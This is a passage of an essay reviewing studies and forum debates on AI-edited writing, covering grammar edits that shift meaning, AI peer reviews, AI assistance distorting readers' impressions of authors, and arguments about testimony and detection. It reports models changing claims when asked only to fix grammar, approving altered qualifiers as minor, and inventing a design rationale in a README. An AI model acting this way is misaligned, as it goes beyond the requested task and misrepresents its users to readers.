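Removing the feedback made the shift much smaller. Measured with the other embedding program, Gemini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.033 with feedback and 0.012 without it, and GPT-5 mini's moved them by 0.042 and 0.013. Most of the "grammar-only" shift therefore seems to come from a prompt that gave the models two conflicting tasks. Even when the average shift is small, an edit could still occasionally reverse a sentence's meaning.

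The results also don't show what a human copy editor would have done with the same drafts and instructions. Students revising their own work have good reasons to leave most of it alone, so some of the difference may be between authors and editors rather than between people and models. All three models were also small and cheap. Stronger models may follow an instruction to fix grammar more faithfully, so the results are a poor guide to how often the best models of late 2026 make such mistakes.

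A writer might ask a second model whether an edit kept the meaning. Kaliutau tested this on 80 passages by changing one qualifier in each, such as replacing "roughly" with "exactly". Four models judged each passage twice, once with only that change and once with the surrounding sentences reworded as well. The altered sentence was identical both times, but the models approved it 23 to 60 percentage points more often in the reworded passage. DeepSeek's model rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but approved it in the reworded passage, calling it minor.

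The judges did better when the prompt included a short checklist of features to look at, such as certainty, frequency and scope. Three of the four then approved at most one altered passage each, though Google's Gemma still approved 19 of 80. Kaliutau chose the changes deliberately, so the experiment measures how well models detect them, not how often ordinary editing introduces them. It also suggests that light editing is easier to check than heavy editing, because a changed qualifier stands out when the sentences around it stay the same.

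### Peer reviews written by models

Abdulhai and colleagues then studied reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The conference prohibited reviewers from generating reviews with AI, and senior colleagues could see who wrote each one. Even so, the detector Pangram classified about 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that each had one fully human and one fully AI-generated review.

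The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human reviews 4.13, a gap of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper's abstract calls this gap "a full point" and its results section calls it 10%, but the AI average is about 7% higher than the human average.

Human and AI reviews differed more in their reasons than in their scores. About 14% of human reviews listed a lack of clarity among a paper's main weaknesses, compared with about 6% of AI reviews. AI reviews were more likely to discuss reproducibility and scalability. Researchers reviewed by AI could learn to value clarity less, since they would be criticized less often for unclear writing.

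Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that the AI reviews went to better papers. But reviewers who break the rules to save time may be more lenient, or less interested in the paper, than those who don't. There is no human draft to compare with the review, so nobody can tell whether the model changed a reviewer's opinion or supplied one the reviewer never had. The peer reviews are evidence about delegating judgement to a model, but provide little evidence about editing.

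### What readers wrongly infer about the author

An edit can also mislead readers about the person behind a text, even when that person has read and approved it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three full-sized models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o. In the study, 1,501 people in the UK each gave their opinions on three political proposals. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A model then received the rating, the list or the paragraph and wrote its own version. The writers could edit that version until it reflected their opinion, and then chose which version they would use to explain their view.

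The writers changed the model's text only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better than their own text did.

Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved. They answered 29 questions about each text and its author. The main analysis left out cases where the writer preferred their own paragraph to the AI version, because that version would probably never have reached a reader.

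| What readers judged | Effect of AI assistance |
|---|---|
| How informative the text was | +23.4 points out of 100 |
| How clear it was | +9.5 |
| How optimistic the writer seemed | +9.6 |
| How confident the writer seemed | +7.8 |
| How extreme the writer's opinion seemed | +4.5 |
| How angry the writer seemed | −3.7 |
| Whether the writer was a native English speaker | Odds 4.1 times higher |
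| How educated the writer seemed | Odds of a higher level 5.3 times higher |

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If half the readers of a person's own paragraph took them for a native speaker, odds 4.1 times higher would mean that about 80% did so after AI assistance. Readers also thought the AI-assisted writers earned more and were slightly more likely to be white. The same people wrote both sets of paragraphs, so their education and income hadn't changed.

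The confidence result is most relevant to technical forums, where readers often judge a stranger's reliability from their prose. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed least confident gained about 18 points with AI, while those who already seemed very confident gained about 3, so a reader would find it harder to tell a hesitant author from a sure one.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers said about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate overall. This is evidence against the objection that the model might be correcting a false impression, for example by helping a confident person who writes awkwardly come across as confident.

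The change was also roughly half as large when the model received a finished paragraph instead of only a rating. Averaged over the questions that used a 100-point scale, it was 10.5 points when the model saw only a rating, 6.0 when it was asked to "improve" a finished paragraph, and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" one. The experiment didn't include proofreading or light editing, where the effects might be smaller still.

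Heavy users in the money experiment produced more neutral essays, while the political writers in the other study seemed more extreme. This is probably because the political writers had always given the model a position to argue, whereas someone asking for an essay about money might give it only the question. A model may write a balanced survey when it is given only a question, but argue a position more firmly than the writer would. This can't be a general rule, because it doesn't explain the softened essay about self-driving cars.

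On a 100-point scale of acceptance, writers rated seeming clearer at 80.8 and seeming more politically extreme at 35.0. Yet in a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about these effects did not reliably make people edit more or choose the AI version less often. The survey's low stakes may partly explain this, since people might be more careful with a post that carries their name.

Röttger and colleagues then tried to stop the models from making people seem more extreme. Without any intervention, the effect was 7.4 points. A 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position left it at 6.2, a reduction that could be due to chance. In a more elaborate method, the model wrote ten candidate paragraphs, and a program trained on readers' ratings picked one that it predicted would convey about as strong an opinion as the writer's own. This cut the effect to 3.4 points, but writers then preferred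 the AI version only 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%. The more faithful texts also had less of the clarity and confidence writers had liked.

This matters for the claim of narrow misalignment. A model that reverses an argument when asked to fix grammar has failed its user, but it may simply lack competence, with no deeper cause in training. When a model makes users sound surer than they are, it goes against what they say they want, yet they prefer the resulting text. Developers who train on choices between texts will see that preference but not the users' objection to the change.

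Further experiments found that the false impressions can affect what readers do. In a game with real money, 802 readers divided 20 pence between themselves and an author, who might return some of it. They gave AI-assisted authors about 1.6 pence more. Among 7,996 other readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further than human ones. Both effects were largest for the paragraphs where AI had most changed readers' impressions. But AI changes impressions most when the original writing is weak, so some of that pattern may come from comparing AI-assisted paragraphs with worse human ones.

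### Dictation cleaned up by a model

Forum writers who use models carefully often say that none of this applies to them. A commenter on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* dictated drafts word for word, gave Claude the transcripts with samples of past writing, and edited what came back. The commenter hadn't noticed Claude adding or leaving out any points. They were two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts and said they would be very sad if they had to label all of it as AI output under LessWrong's rules on heavy editing.

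The same person later corrected themselves after rereading the cleaned-up transcripts, which they had found "basically useless" and were now rewriting entirely by hand. They thought this was largely not Claude's fault, because the posts explained complicated ideas and the dictation hadn't been detailed enough. When another user asked how anyone could get so far without noticing, the writer said they had already understood the points when they read the text. It would have made sense to them three months earlier, but to hardly anyone else. The transcripts were still useful as a skeleton, though the writer replaced almost every sentence.

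Neel Nanda, who works in a similar way with Gemini, reports no such loss. He says most of the wording in his posts is his own and he cuts anything from the model that he considers false. Moderators looked at four of his posts and thought they were fine, and LessWrong's detector scored all four at zero. One moderator said this kind of process is acceptable when it begins and ends with a lot of human work. Another was surprised by how badly people judge whether they stand behind an AI-edited text, and said some established users make this mistake too.

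The abandoned series shows that a writer can sincerely report no loss and be wrong about whether the text works. It doesn't show that Claude changed anyone's meaning, because its author blamed gaps in the dictation, and a rough draft typed by hand might have had the same gaps. Smooth prose may have made them harder to see, though one case can't establish that. This would fit the policy post's warning that AI style tends to "make people's eyes slide off of it".

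Nanda's experience is also limited evidence. A detector score of zero means that the posts don't read like typical AI text, but it doesn't measure whether each claim is as strong as he intended. His own review is better evidence, because he knows what he meant and could check the result against the full draft he dictates, a record that someone who starts from a one-line prompt doesn't have.

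## The argument that AI text is not the author's testimony

Suppose a model edits a post without changing any of its claims. Some readers would still object, because they want to hear from the person whose name is on it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, gives the argument for this view that LessWrong's moderators later drew on for their policy. *Testimony* here means a statement that a person makes as their own, and that others can ask them to explain and hold them to. The argument has four steps:

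1. When people share words, readers care about the words, but they care even more about the thinking that produced them.
2. The text that models wrote in 2025 had no such thinking behind it.
3. That text therefore can't do the job that human text does in communication.
4. People shouldn't share it as though someone had written it, and readers shouldn't read it that way.

Step 1 depends on readers keeping a rough record of who has been right before, and about what, because most of a stranger's claims are hard to check. They may trust one member on mathematics and another on photography. The record only works if members let their mistakes count, and someone who answers a correction with "that was just the model" wants only their good posts to count.

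Readers also want to ask the author what they considered and rejected, what still confuses them, and which claim they would give up first. Even clumsy wording can help readers, since it may show where the author's thinking is weak.

Readers also need to know where a claim came from. Benson-Tilsen imagines David, who thinks Alice should be ostracized because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David is mistaking one source for two.

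Language models could make this mistake common. Suppose two forum members report that the retry loop causes the cache bug. Each report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and the reader starts at even odds. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If both members just repeated the same answer from the same model, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. A more reliable model would make the first report more convincing, but the second would still add nothing.

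### Whether text screens off thought

An obvious reply is that readers never see an author's thoughts. If two people think differently but publish exactly the same words, the reader gets the same thing either way. Benson-Tilsen describes this as the idea that text "screens off" thought, and rejects it. The term comes from probability theory. A text $T$ screens off the thought process $H$ from something the reader wants to know, $W$, if

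$$P(W \mid T, H) = P(W \mid T)$$

In words, once you have read the text, learning how someone produced it wouldn't change what you believe about $W$.

Whether this holds depends on what $W$ is. A commenter on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* compared two imaginary posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a claim about repeatedly applying a simple rule to a whole number. Anyone can check the number, so it doesn't matter whether a model produced it. The other post collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses from interviews in nursing homes. If a model made up the accounts, the post is worthless, even if no reader could tell.

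In the programmer's note, for example, "Seen it twice" is evidence about the bug only if the programmer saw it twice, and a model could have added the phrase to make the note sound convincing.

The same commenter was worried about a LessWrong post written with Claude's help, and picked out several first-person lines, including one about the author spending a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager. The lines were honest, but readers could only know that once the author published the original draft, which contained them word for word.

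Benson-Tilsen also points out that real AI text isn't identical to what the person would have written, and that it contains vague words that seem to make sense until you think about them. This is a complaint about quality, and better models could fix the problem. His thought experiment with identical texts rules out any difference in quality, so that argument is about origin.

### Three versions of the argument

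Critics have mostly attacked step 2, the claim about what models lack. But people can reach a similar conclusion without that claim, so it helps to separate three versions of the argument.

| Version | What is wrong with posting AI text as one's own | If models come to hold beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| No mind | Nobody thought what the text says | Fails, or is much weaker |
| Not this author | The text doesn't show what the poster thinks | Survives, with the model as a kind of ghostwriter |
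| Vouching | The poster implies that every sentence is worth reading, and may not have checked | Survives unchanged |

Benson-Tilsen defends a limited version of the no-mind argument. In the comments, he granted that models may well have the mental states needed for grammar, or for knowing that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq. He thinks they lack the deeper states that generate new concepts, which people need for novel science. Commenters answered that GPT-5 could already run code, look things up and correct itself during a task. Benson-Tilsen stated his premise as of 2025, and claims about what models can't do need rechecking with each new generation.

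Philosophers have also asked whether a chatbot can *assert* something, rather than just produce a sentence that looks like an assertion. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about the day. The toddler has some of the abilities that assertion requires, in partial form, and they call this *proto-assertion*. They also cite an experiment in which researchers found patterns inside two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting those patterns made the models treat false statements as true. If models already have something like beliefs, it is too simple to say that there is nothing behind the text.

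Beliefs may not be enough for assertion, though. Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* (2025) that an entity can only assert things if others can sanction it for getting them wrong. As Williams and Bayne explain, this means that losing credibility must be bad for the entity. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. The reports change how the thermometer works, but they aren't bad for it. A commenter on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* suggested giving models their own accounts and letting them gain or lose karma, the site's points for well-received posts. By Butlin and Viebahn's test, this would help only if the model cared about its karma.

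Even so, people can learn from text without a mind behind it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses an airport loudspeaker announcement that tells a passenger where to go whether it comes from an employee or a computer. Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, adds that people already check AI output for truth, challenge it and cite it as a source. Someone who only wants to fix the cache bug may not care who, if anyone, thought of the solution. The no-mind version of the argument is therefore a poor basis for a general rule.

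The philosophers mostly have in mind a person talking directly to a chatbot. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, limits the term "AI-testimony" to output that reaches someone with no other human directly involved. A forum post usually involves a person who chose to publish it, and readers will assume that it expresses that person's views. The claim that the text is not that person's testimony therefore doesn't depend on what models are. As one commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay wrote, the text is "not your testimony, regardless of whether or not it is 'testimony'."

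LessWrong's policy post, *New LessWrong Editor!*, supports this version by comparing AI text to plagiarism. People usually object to plagiarism because it steals credit, but it also misleads readers about what the poster believes. If models had beliefs, readers of AI text would be getting the model's beliefs under the poster's name. A poster who is asked why they are so confident may have to admit that they aren't, and that they hadn't noticed how confident the sentence sounded.

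This can happen even when the model does exactly what its user asked, so the argument isn't evidence of narrow misalignment. The problem is how the person presents the text, and a clear label would fix much of it.

Raemon, the LessWrong moderator, makes the vouching version of the argument, which is less about false "I" statements than about the implied promise that each sentence is worth reading. When every sentence takes work to write, writers have a reason to leave out the ones that add little. A model lets the poster add sentences with almost no effort, but each reader still has to spend time on them. The same complaint applies to a long quotation from a human source. This version also permits more AI writing than the others. Someone who gets ten paragraphs from a model and posts only the two worth reading has kept the promise, even though they wrote neither.

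### Clear prose as evidence of clear thought

Justis Mills, who edits drafts for LessWrong members, argues that AI has made good writing a weaker sign of clear thought. People who write about something they don't understand usually produce a mess, and they can't fix it until they sort out the idea, so readers used to be able to infer clear thought from clear prose. But a model can write clearly about a vague idea and add the citations and caveats that readers associate with careful work.

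Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, shows how much difference this could make. Let $G$ mean that a post contains a good idea and $C$ that its prose is clear:

$$P(G \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(C \mid G)\,P(G) + P(C \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose one idea in five is good. Before AI, 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones came out as clear prose, so a clear post had a good idea with probability

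$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.16}{0.24} \approx 67\%$$

With AI, 90% of good ideas and 80% of bad ones come out clear, and the probability falls to $0.18/0.82$, or about 22%. That is barely higher than the 20% a reader would have guessed without looking at the prose. For 100 posts, the numbers are:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas in clear prose | 16 | 18 |
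| Bad ideas in clear prose | 8 | 64 |
| Good ideas in muddled prose | 4 | 2 |
| Bad ideas in muddled prose | 72 | 16 |
| Chance that a clear post has a good idea | 67% | 22% |
| Chance that a muddled post has a good idea | 5% | 11% |

In this example, AI helps two more good ideas and 56 more bad ones reach readers in clear prose. Newcomers suffer most because readers have no record of their earlier ideas to judge by. If readers know from experience that 80% of an author's ideas are good, the chance that a clear post by that author contains a good idea is still 82%, down from 97% without AI.

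The result also depends on who uses the models. If AI mainly helped knowledgeable people with weak English take part, and half of their ideas were good, 53% of clear posts would contain a good idea. If it mainly attracted people who post whatever a model gives them, and only one idea in 20 was good, about 6% would.

The study of political paragraphs by Röttger and colleagues gives the general pattern some support, since AI made hesitant and confident writers seem closer in confidence. But the study didn't measure whether their ideas were good, so the assumption that AI gives 80% of bad ideas clear prose is still a guess.

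If readers can recognize AI prose, clear writing that sounds human keeps its value as evidence, and it makes sense to skip posts that sound like AI. Blind tests would be needed to establish how reliably readers can recognize AI prose.

Writing can also improve the thought. Mills once asked Claude to revise a paper's abstract in response to reviewers' comments, and the result looked good. Mills then rewrote it from scratch and noticed unnecessary material and misplaced emphasis that had been easy to miss when skimming. Benson-Tilsen says that writing always gives him new thoughts. If this is common, people who delegate their first draft will start with fewer good ideas, and the share of good ideas will fall below one in five. Two writers' experiences can't show how large the effect is.

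### The writer's effort

Oxide, a computer company, makes a related argument in Request for Discussion (RFD) 576, its guidelines on using language models. Simon Willison (2025), in *Using LLMs at Oxide*, credits the document to Bryan Cantrill. Before AI, readers could presume that a text had taken more work to write than it would take them to read. If they got stuck, they could assume that the writer understood the passage and that it was worth another try. The person who posts AI prose may not have read it, and the reader may be struggling with a passage that makes no sense.

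In *The social contract of writing*, Johanna Larsson goes further, saying that a writer who saves effort by using a model breaks the contract even if the content is correct and well researched. It is hard to see why effort should matter that much, since an expert who can explain something clearly in ten minutes doesn't cheat anyone. A reader who is stuck needs the writer to understand the subject, and effort was useful mainly as a sign of that understanding.

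Oxide's rules fit this more moderate view. Staff must write their own e-mails, chat messages and public texts such as blog posts. Before publishing a public text, they must check that the detector Pangram classifies it as entirely human. But they may use a model to generate documentation or detailed responses to requests for proposals, because readers want these to be correct and don't much care who wrote them. The employee must still check the result and take responsibility for it. By the same reasoning, installation instructions on Stack Exchange need a human author less than an opinion piece on LessWrong does.

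The imbalance of effort can do harm even if the poster understands every word. In *Narrowed Any*, a discussion on the Swift programming language forum, a participant warned that an LLM can easily dominate a conversation by generating so much text that everyone else spends their time trying to keep up and eventually gives up. The participant wanted people to check the accuracy and length of everything a model writes for them, and thought that someone who did this properly would probably never save any time.

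Willison (2026) has a simpler rule for his own blog. He himself writes anything that expresses an opinion or uses "I". He sometimes lets a model write a README, the introduction to a software project, but he removes claims that something "is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because the model made up that reason.

The rule about "I" is narrower than his example. The sentence he removes has no "I", but it reports what the designer intended, which the model may not know. "Seen it twice" has no "I" either. A better test might be whether a sentence reports something only the author can know. One moderator commenting on *New LessWrong Editor!* wants posts to mention such things often, for example that a result surprised the author or that something felt off. The moderator thinks that if a model invented these experiences, editing usually can't turn the text back into testimony.

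### Middle cases and borrowed words

Most people who use models seriously don't post raw output, so a rule that only separates AI text from human text is of little use to them. Benson-Tilsen says that AI text "categorically" fails as communication, but he also writes that "the more you change it, the less my objection applies, quantitatively." These statements are hard to reconcile if the argument is about whole posts, but the argument works better if it is about individual claims. An author may have chosen and checked nine claims in a heavily edited post and overlooked a tenth that the model added. The tenth isn't their testimony, and a reader who asks about it won't get a useful answer. The amount of AI wording suggests how often this might happen, but it doesn't show whether any particular claim is the author's.

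Benson-Tilsen addresses another argument to people who check their AI text. If the text makes a surprising claim they haven't investigated, they shouldn't post it. If they have investigated the claim, they could write something better themselves. If the text says nothing surprising, there is little reason to post it.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that anyone who has investigated a subject can write well about it. A commenter on *Policy for LLM writing on LessWrong*, who speaks fluent English as a foreign language and can explain academic work in their field, said that it was very hard to write clearly enough for the site without sounding like AI. Benson-Tilsen would rather read the flawed original, because he might be able to work out what the person meant. Other readers may be less patient. In the example above, only 5% of muddled posts had a good idea before AI, so readers had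 good reason to skip them.

Some people object that authors can stand behind words they didn't write. Politicians give speeches that speechwriters wrote, and the public still holds the politicians to what they said. Philosophers call a statement that one party makes on another's behalf a *proxy assertion*. Williams and Bayne, following Butlin and Viebahn, distinguish a person who reads out someone else's script from a spokesperson who has to interpret what their employer thinks. A model that removes the "um"s from dictation is closer to the script reader, while one that turns three bullet points into a post is more like the spokesperson, and the post may misrepresent what the author thinks.

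An author who reads the model's guess, agrees with it and posts it has made it their own. Butlin and Viebahn accept that AI systems can generate proxy assertions for people. Sparrow and Flenady argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that a machine's output can justify a belief only once a person takes responsibility for it, which implies that a person can do so. AI wording can therefore become an author's testimony, and Benson-Tilsen's conclusion is too strong if it means this is impossible.

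*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) argues that accepting responsibility for a machine's public statement doesn't supply the grounds for it. Similarly, a programmer may sincerely stand behind an AI-written post about the retry loop but be unable to give evidence for it when asked. Sparrow and Flenady note that "the machine said so" is an excuse for having made the claim, not a reason to believe it. They also think it may be unfair to hold people responsible for output they had no way to check.

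Audiences also know that politicians use speechwriters. They treat a speech as a commitment and are unlikely to study its phrasing for clues to how the politician reasons. Forum readers do look for such clues unless someone tells them not to. Neel Nanda suggested a label saying that he stands by the content as much as if he had written it himself. The label would tell readers what they can hold him to, but they would still learn less from the wording than from his own. Oxide sees a risk in disclosure, because people may mention AI to distance themselves from what they publish.

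People also post things they can't defend when no model was involved. When a commenter on *New LessWrong Editor!* said that purely human writing doesn't meet the moderators' standard, another agreed but said AI writing was much worse. Benson-Tilsen criticizes human posters too, including himself. He once shared the news that someone had decoded the Voynich manuscript, an old book in an unknown script, and then found out that people had announced the same thing a dozen times before. A person who repeats a claim without checking it fails his standard whether they got it from a news article or from Claude. If Mills is right, the difference is that readers used to be able to tell when people wrote about things they didn't understand.

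## The argument that quality matters and origin does not

Hacker News' *Guidelines* tell members: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." This rule excludes a correct diagnosis of a cache bug if a model tidied its sentences, but allows a wrong and rambling one typed by hand. People who hold the quality view think a forum should care about the quality of the diagnosis.

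### The case for judging only the text

*Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN* argues that dismissing a good comment because AI helped with it is a genetic fallacy, judging an argument by its source instead of its merits. Commenters already use search engines, thesauruses and friends who proofread, so singling out AI editing looks arbitrary. If a friend and a model suggest the same correction, the ban keeps the comment the friend helped with and removes the other, and readers lose something useful for no gain. The piece also argues that nobody can reliably tell a comment lightly polished by AI from a naturally well-written one, and that the site already has rules against shallow comments. It presents this case in a bulleted list, a format readers associate with chatbots, but by its own argument that shouldn't count against it.

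The objection that judging writing by its origin is a fallacy works best for arguments that readers can check on the page, and less well for first-hand reports such as "seen it twice".

Human authorship doesn't guarantee quality. In his blog post *AI slop*, the marketing writer Seth Godin describes a 400-page science fiction novel whose author proudly announced that he or she had used no AI. Godin read two pages and called it slop. He thinks people should ask who approved a text rather than who made it.

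The essayist Gwern turns the quality view into a rule in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, which he proposed for LessWrong. A human must improve AI text until it is worth reading and worth training future models on, unless it is posted as a sample of AI text. The person posting it must check that the references exist and support the claims, and that each edit a model made to their draft is an improvement. Gwern doesn't want to ban AI, and hopes it will make people better writers and thinkers.

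This rule requires a human to add something even if the raw output is already good, so it is not quite a pure quality rule. Gwern's reason is that he can paste a comment into Claude himself, so a reply he could have got that way adds nothing to the thread, however well it reads.

*In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026) defends a much larger role for the model. Stafiniak wrote the essay with Claude as a reply to Mills, and he credits Claude on every article on his blog, which is mostly about philosophy of mind. Mills had asked why people don't write the text themselves once their thinking is clear. Stafiniak answers that many of them have full-time jobs, so without a model the text wouldn't get written at all. His own ideas had sat in notebooks for years. With Claude, he develops them over several hours of conversation and publishes about one article a day.

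If Stafiniak is right that readers would otherwise have had nothing, it is unfair to compare his articles with better ones he might have written by hand. Some of the articles may not be worth reading, but a ban would discard the good ones too.

### Why readers may never notice good AI prose

Mills claimed that people who pay attention will know when someone has used AI. A commenter replied that this belief is self-reinforcing. When readers see bad prose with familiar tics, they blame AI and become more confident that AI prose is bad. They mistake good AI prose without the tics for human writing, and they count human prose with the tics as more bad AI prose. They never discover either mistake unless someone tells them where the texts came from.

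The commenter compared this to people who were sure they could hear the difference between mp3s and uncompressed music. They could hear it when the mp3s were poor, but when they couldn't, they assumed they were listening to the uncompressed version.

Suppose a reader sees 100 AI-assisted posts, half of them good, and recognizes 40 of the bad ones but only 5 of the good ones as AI-assisted. Of the 45 recognized posts, 89% are bad. The reader would reasonably conclude that AI-assisted posts are nearly always bad, although only half of them are.

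Mills answered that being fooled by good AI prose would be good for everyone, but that much of what people post is plainly bad and the people posting it don't see a problem. Advice to avoid AI "unless you're good at it" wouldn't stop them, because they already think they're good at it. The commenter didn't object to the advice, only to the claim that people can tell when prose is AI-generated, and thought blind tests were almost the only useful evidence on whether they can.

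### Who can recognize AI text

Blind tests suggest that people who often write with models are much better at recognizing AI text than other readers. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) paired articles from American newspapers and magazines with AI articles that had the same titles. Four people who didn't use models for writing judged 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. They correctly identified 56.7% of the AI articles but also labeled about half of the human ones as AI, and rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

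Five people who often wrote with models caught 92.7% of the same AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. They judged 300 articles in all, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro, and their majority vote was wrong about one. The vote stayed accurate even when the researchers had a model paraphrase the articles or try to make them sound human. The researchers found one excellent reader and then recruited four with similar habits, so the results show what some frequent users can do. One of the five caught only 5 of the 30 plain o1-pro articles.

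Other readers are worse at telling AI text from human text. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 people whose accuracy was 50–52%. It also reports that training raised accuracy only to about 55% in tests with the much older GPT-3.

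Forum members more often use AI to revise their own drafts. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of revision in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma3:4b, a small Google model, revise six LinkedIn posts from before 2020. Each of 214 readers rated one original and three revised posts before any mention of AI, then judged who had written them.

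Readers were right 49.1% of the time, and Joos and colleagues conclude that they couldn't detect the revisions. I think this understates what readers noticed, because they identified 43% of the revised posts as AI but suspected only 22% of the originals. Their overall score was low because AI had revised three-quarters of the posts, while readers tended to assume that a human had written them. Asking the model not to sound like AI didn't help, since readers caught those posts slightly more often than posts the model was simply asked to "refine".

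Readers can sometimes recognize AI-generated text without relying on stock phrases. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one informed reader sorted 120 introductions to research articles, half of them by Claude, and got 108 right, mostly from how the argument was organized. The reader caught all 30 introductions that Claude wrote with instructions to follow a standard scheme for such introductions, and 24 of the 30 it wrote without them. A single reader can't represent reviewers in general, but the result suggests that removing words like "delve" won't hide AI authorship from every reader.

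### What readers think before and after they see a label

Readers' tastes differ as much as their ability to spot AI. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers who had or were studying for graduate degrees in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors, and prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to do the same. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT, or trained it further, on the complete works of 30 of the authors. Readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they thought the AI excerpt was better written. I converted the figures for the prompted models from the paper's odds ratios.

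| Readers | Prompted models | ChatGPT fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| 28 readers with creative-writing training | About 27% | 58% |
| 516 college-educated general readers | About 57% | 70% |

These results are some of the best evidence for the quality view. The trained readers didn't know which excerpts were AI, so their dislike of the prompted models' excerpts must have come from the writing. That dislike disappeared when fine-tuning changed the writing, and the share of AI excerpts that Pangram flagged fell from 97% to 3%. But the excerpts were literary imitations of up to 450 words, and a forum reader also needs to know whether a post is true.

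Authorship labels change how people judge identical text. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) reports an experiment in which 556 people chose which of two passages better matched a given style. One was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, and the other by GPT-4. People chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% when the researchers swapped the labels. The labels swayed thirteen language models about two and a half times as much on the same task, so a forum couldn't avoid the bias by having a model judge instead.

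*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports a similar penalty across 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Participants rated creative writing lower if they believed AI had written it or helped write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, and nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced it. The experiments used ChatGPT and ended in June 2024, so attitudes may have changed.

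A later experiment, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), found no reliable penalty for an AI byline. In it, 254 people each read one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a 7-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with a human byline and 4.52 with an AI byline. The gap of about 4% is not far from the average in the larger study, but the experiment was too small to confirm or rule out a difference of that size. Stories with no byline scored lowest, which dislike of AI doesn't easily explain. The byline had a much clearer effect on how long people thought the writing took. They typically estimated 148 minutes for a human author and 6 minutes for an AI.

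Even blind preferences may not measure quality alone. SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* reports that 54% of more than 86,000 people who took a newspaper quiz preferred the AI passages. In Read Max's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Max Read suggests that people may first guess which passage is human and then prefer it for that reason. They often guess wrong, because they take smooth prose for human and difficult prose for AI. He also points out that preference training prepares models for this kind of side-by-side choice.

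These experiments cannot show whether readers *should* care about origin. Readers may lower their ratings after disclosure out of prejudice, or because they learned something relevant. Either way, the lower ratings give authors a reason not to disclose that they used AI.

### Writing in a second language

A rule against AI text burdens some writers more than others. In July 2026, developers of a compiler for the programming language Haskell discussed a draft policy on LLMs. Moritz Angermann objected that it ignored people for whom English is a second language. He said he would be very happy for contributors to use a model to make their documentation clearer and more natural.

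Wolfgang (2026) replied that people who delegate this work don't train themselves to write better. That may be true, but it mainly hurts the contributor, who may have joined the project to work on a compiler rather than to practise English. Meanwhile, other people need to understand the documentation.

Wolfgang's stronger reply was to reject the comparison with ordinary tools, because users can understand what a text editor does but not how a model behaves. Abdulhai and colleagues showed that a model asked only to fix a student's grammar can reverse a claim. Someone who struggles with English may be less likely to notice. A colleague who knows the software could catch such a mistake in compiler documentation, but only the writer of a personal essay knows what it was supposed to say.

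A scientist commenting under Mills's post wrote that journals won't accept non-native speakers' broken English, which also makes them sound less intelligent than they are. With AI, the scientist said, they sound competent but humourless, which is an improvement, and they no longer have to beg colleagues to correct their papers.

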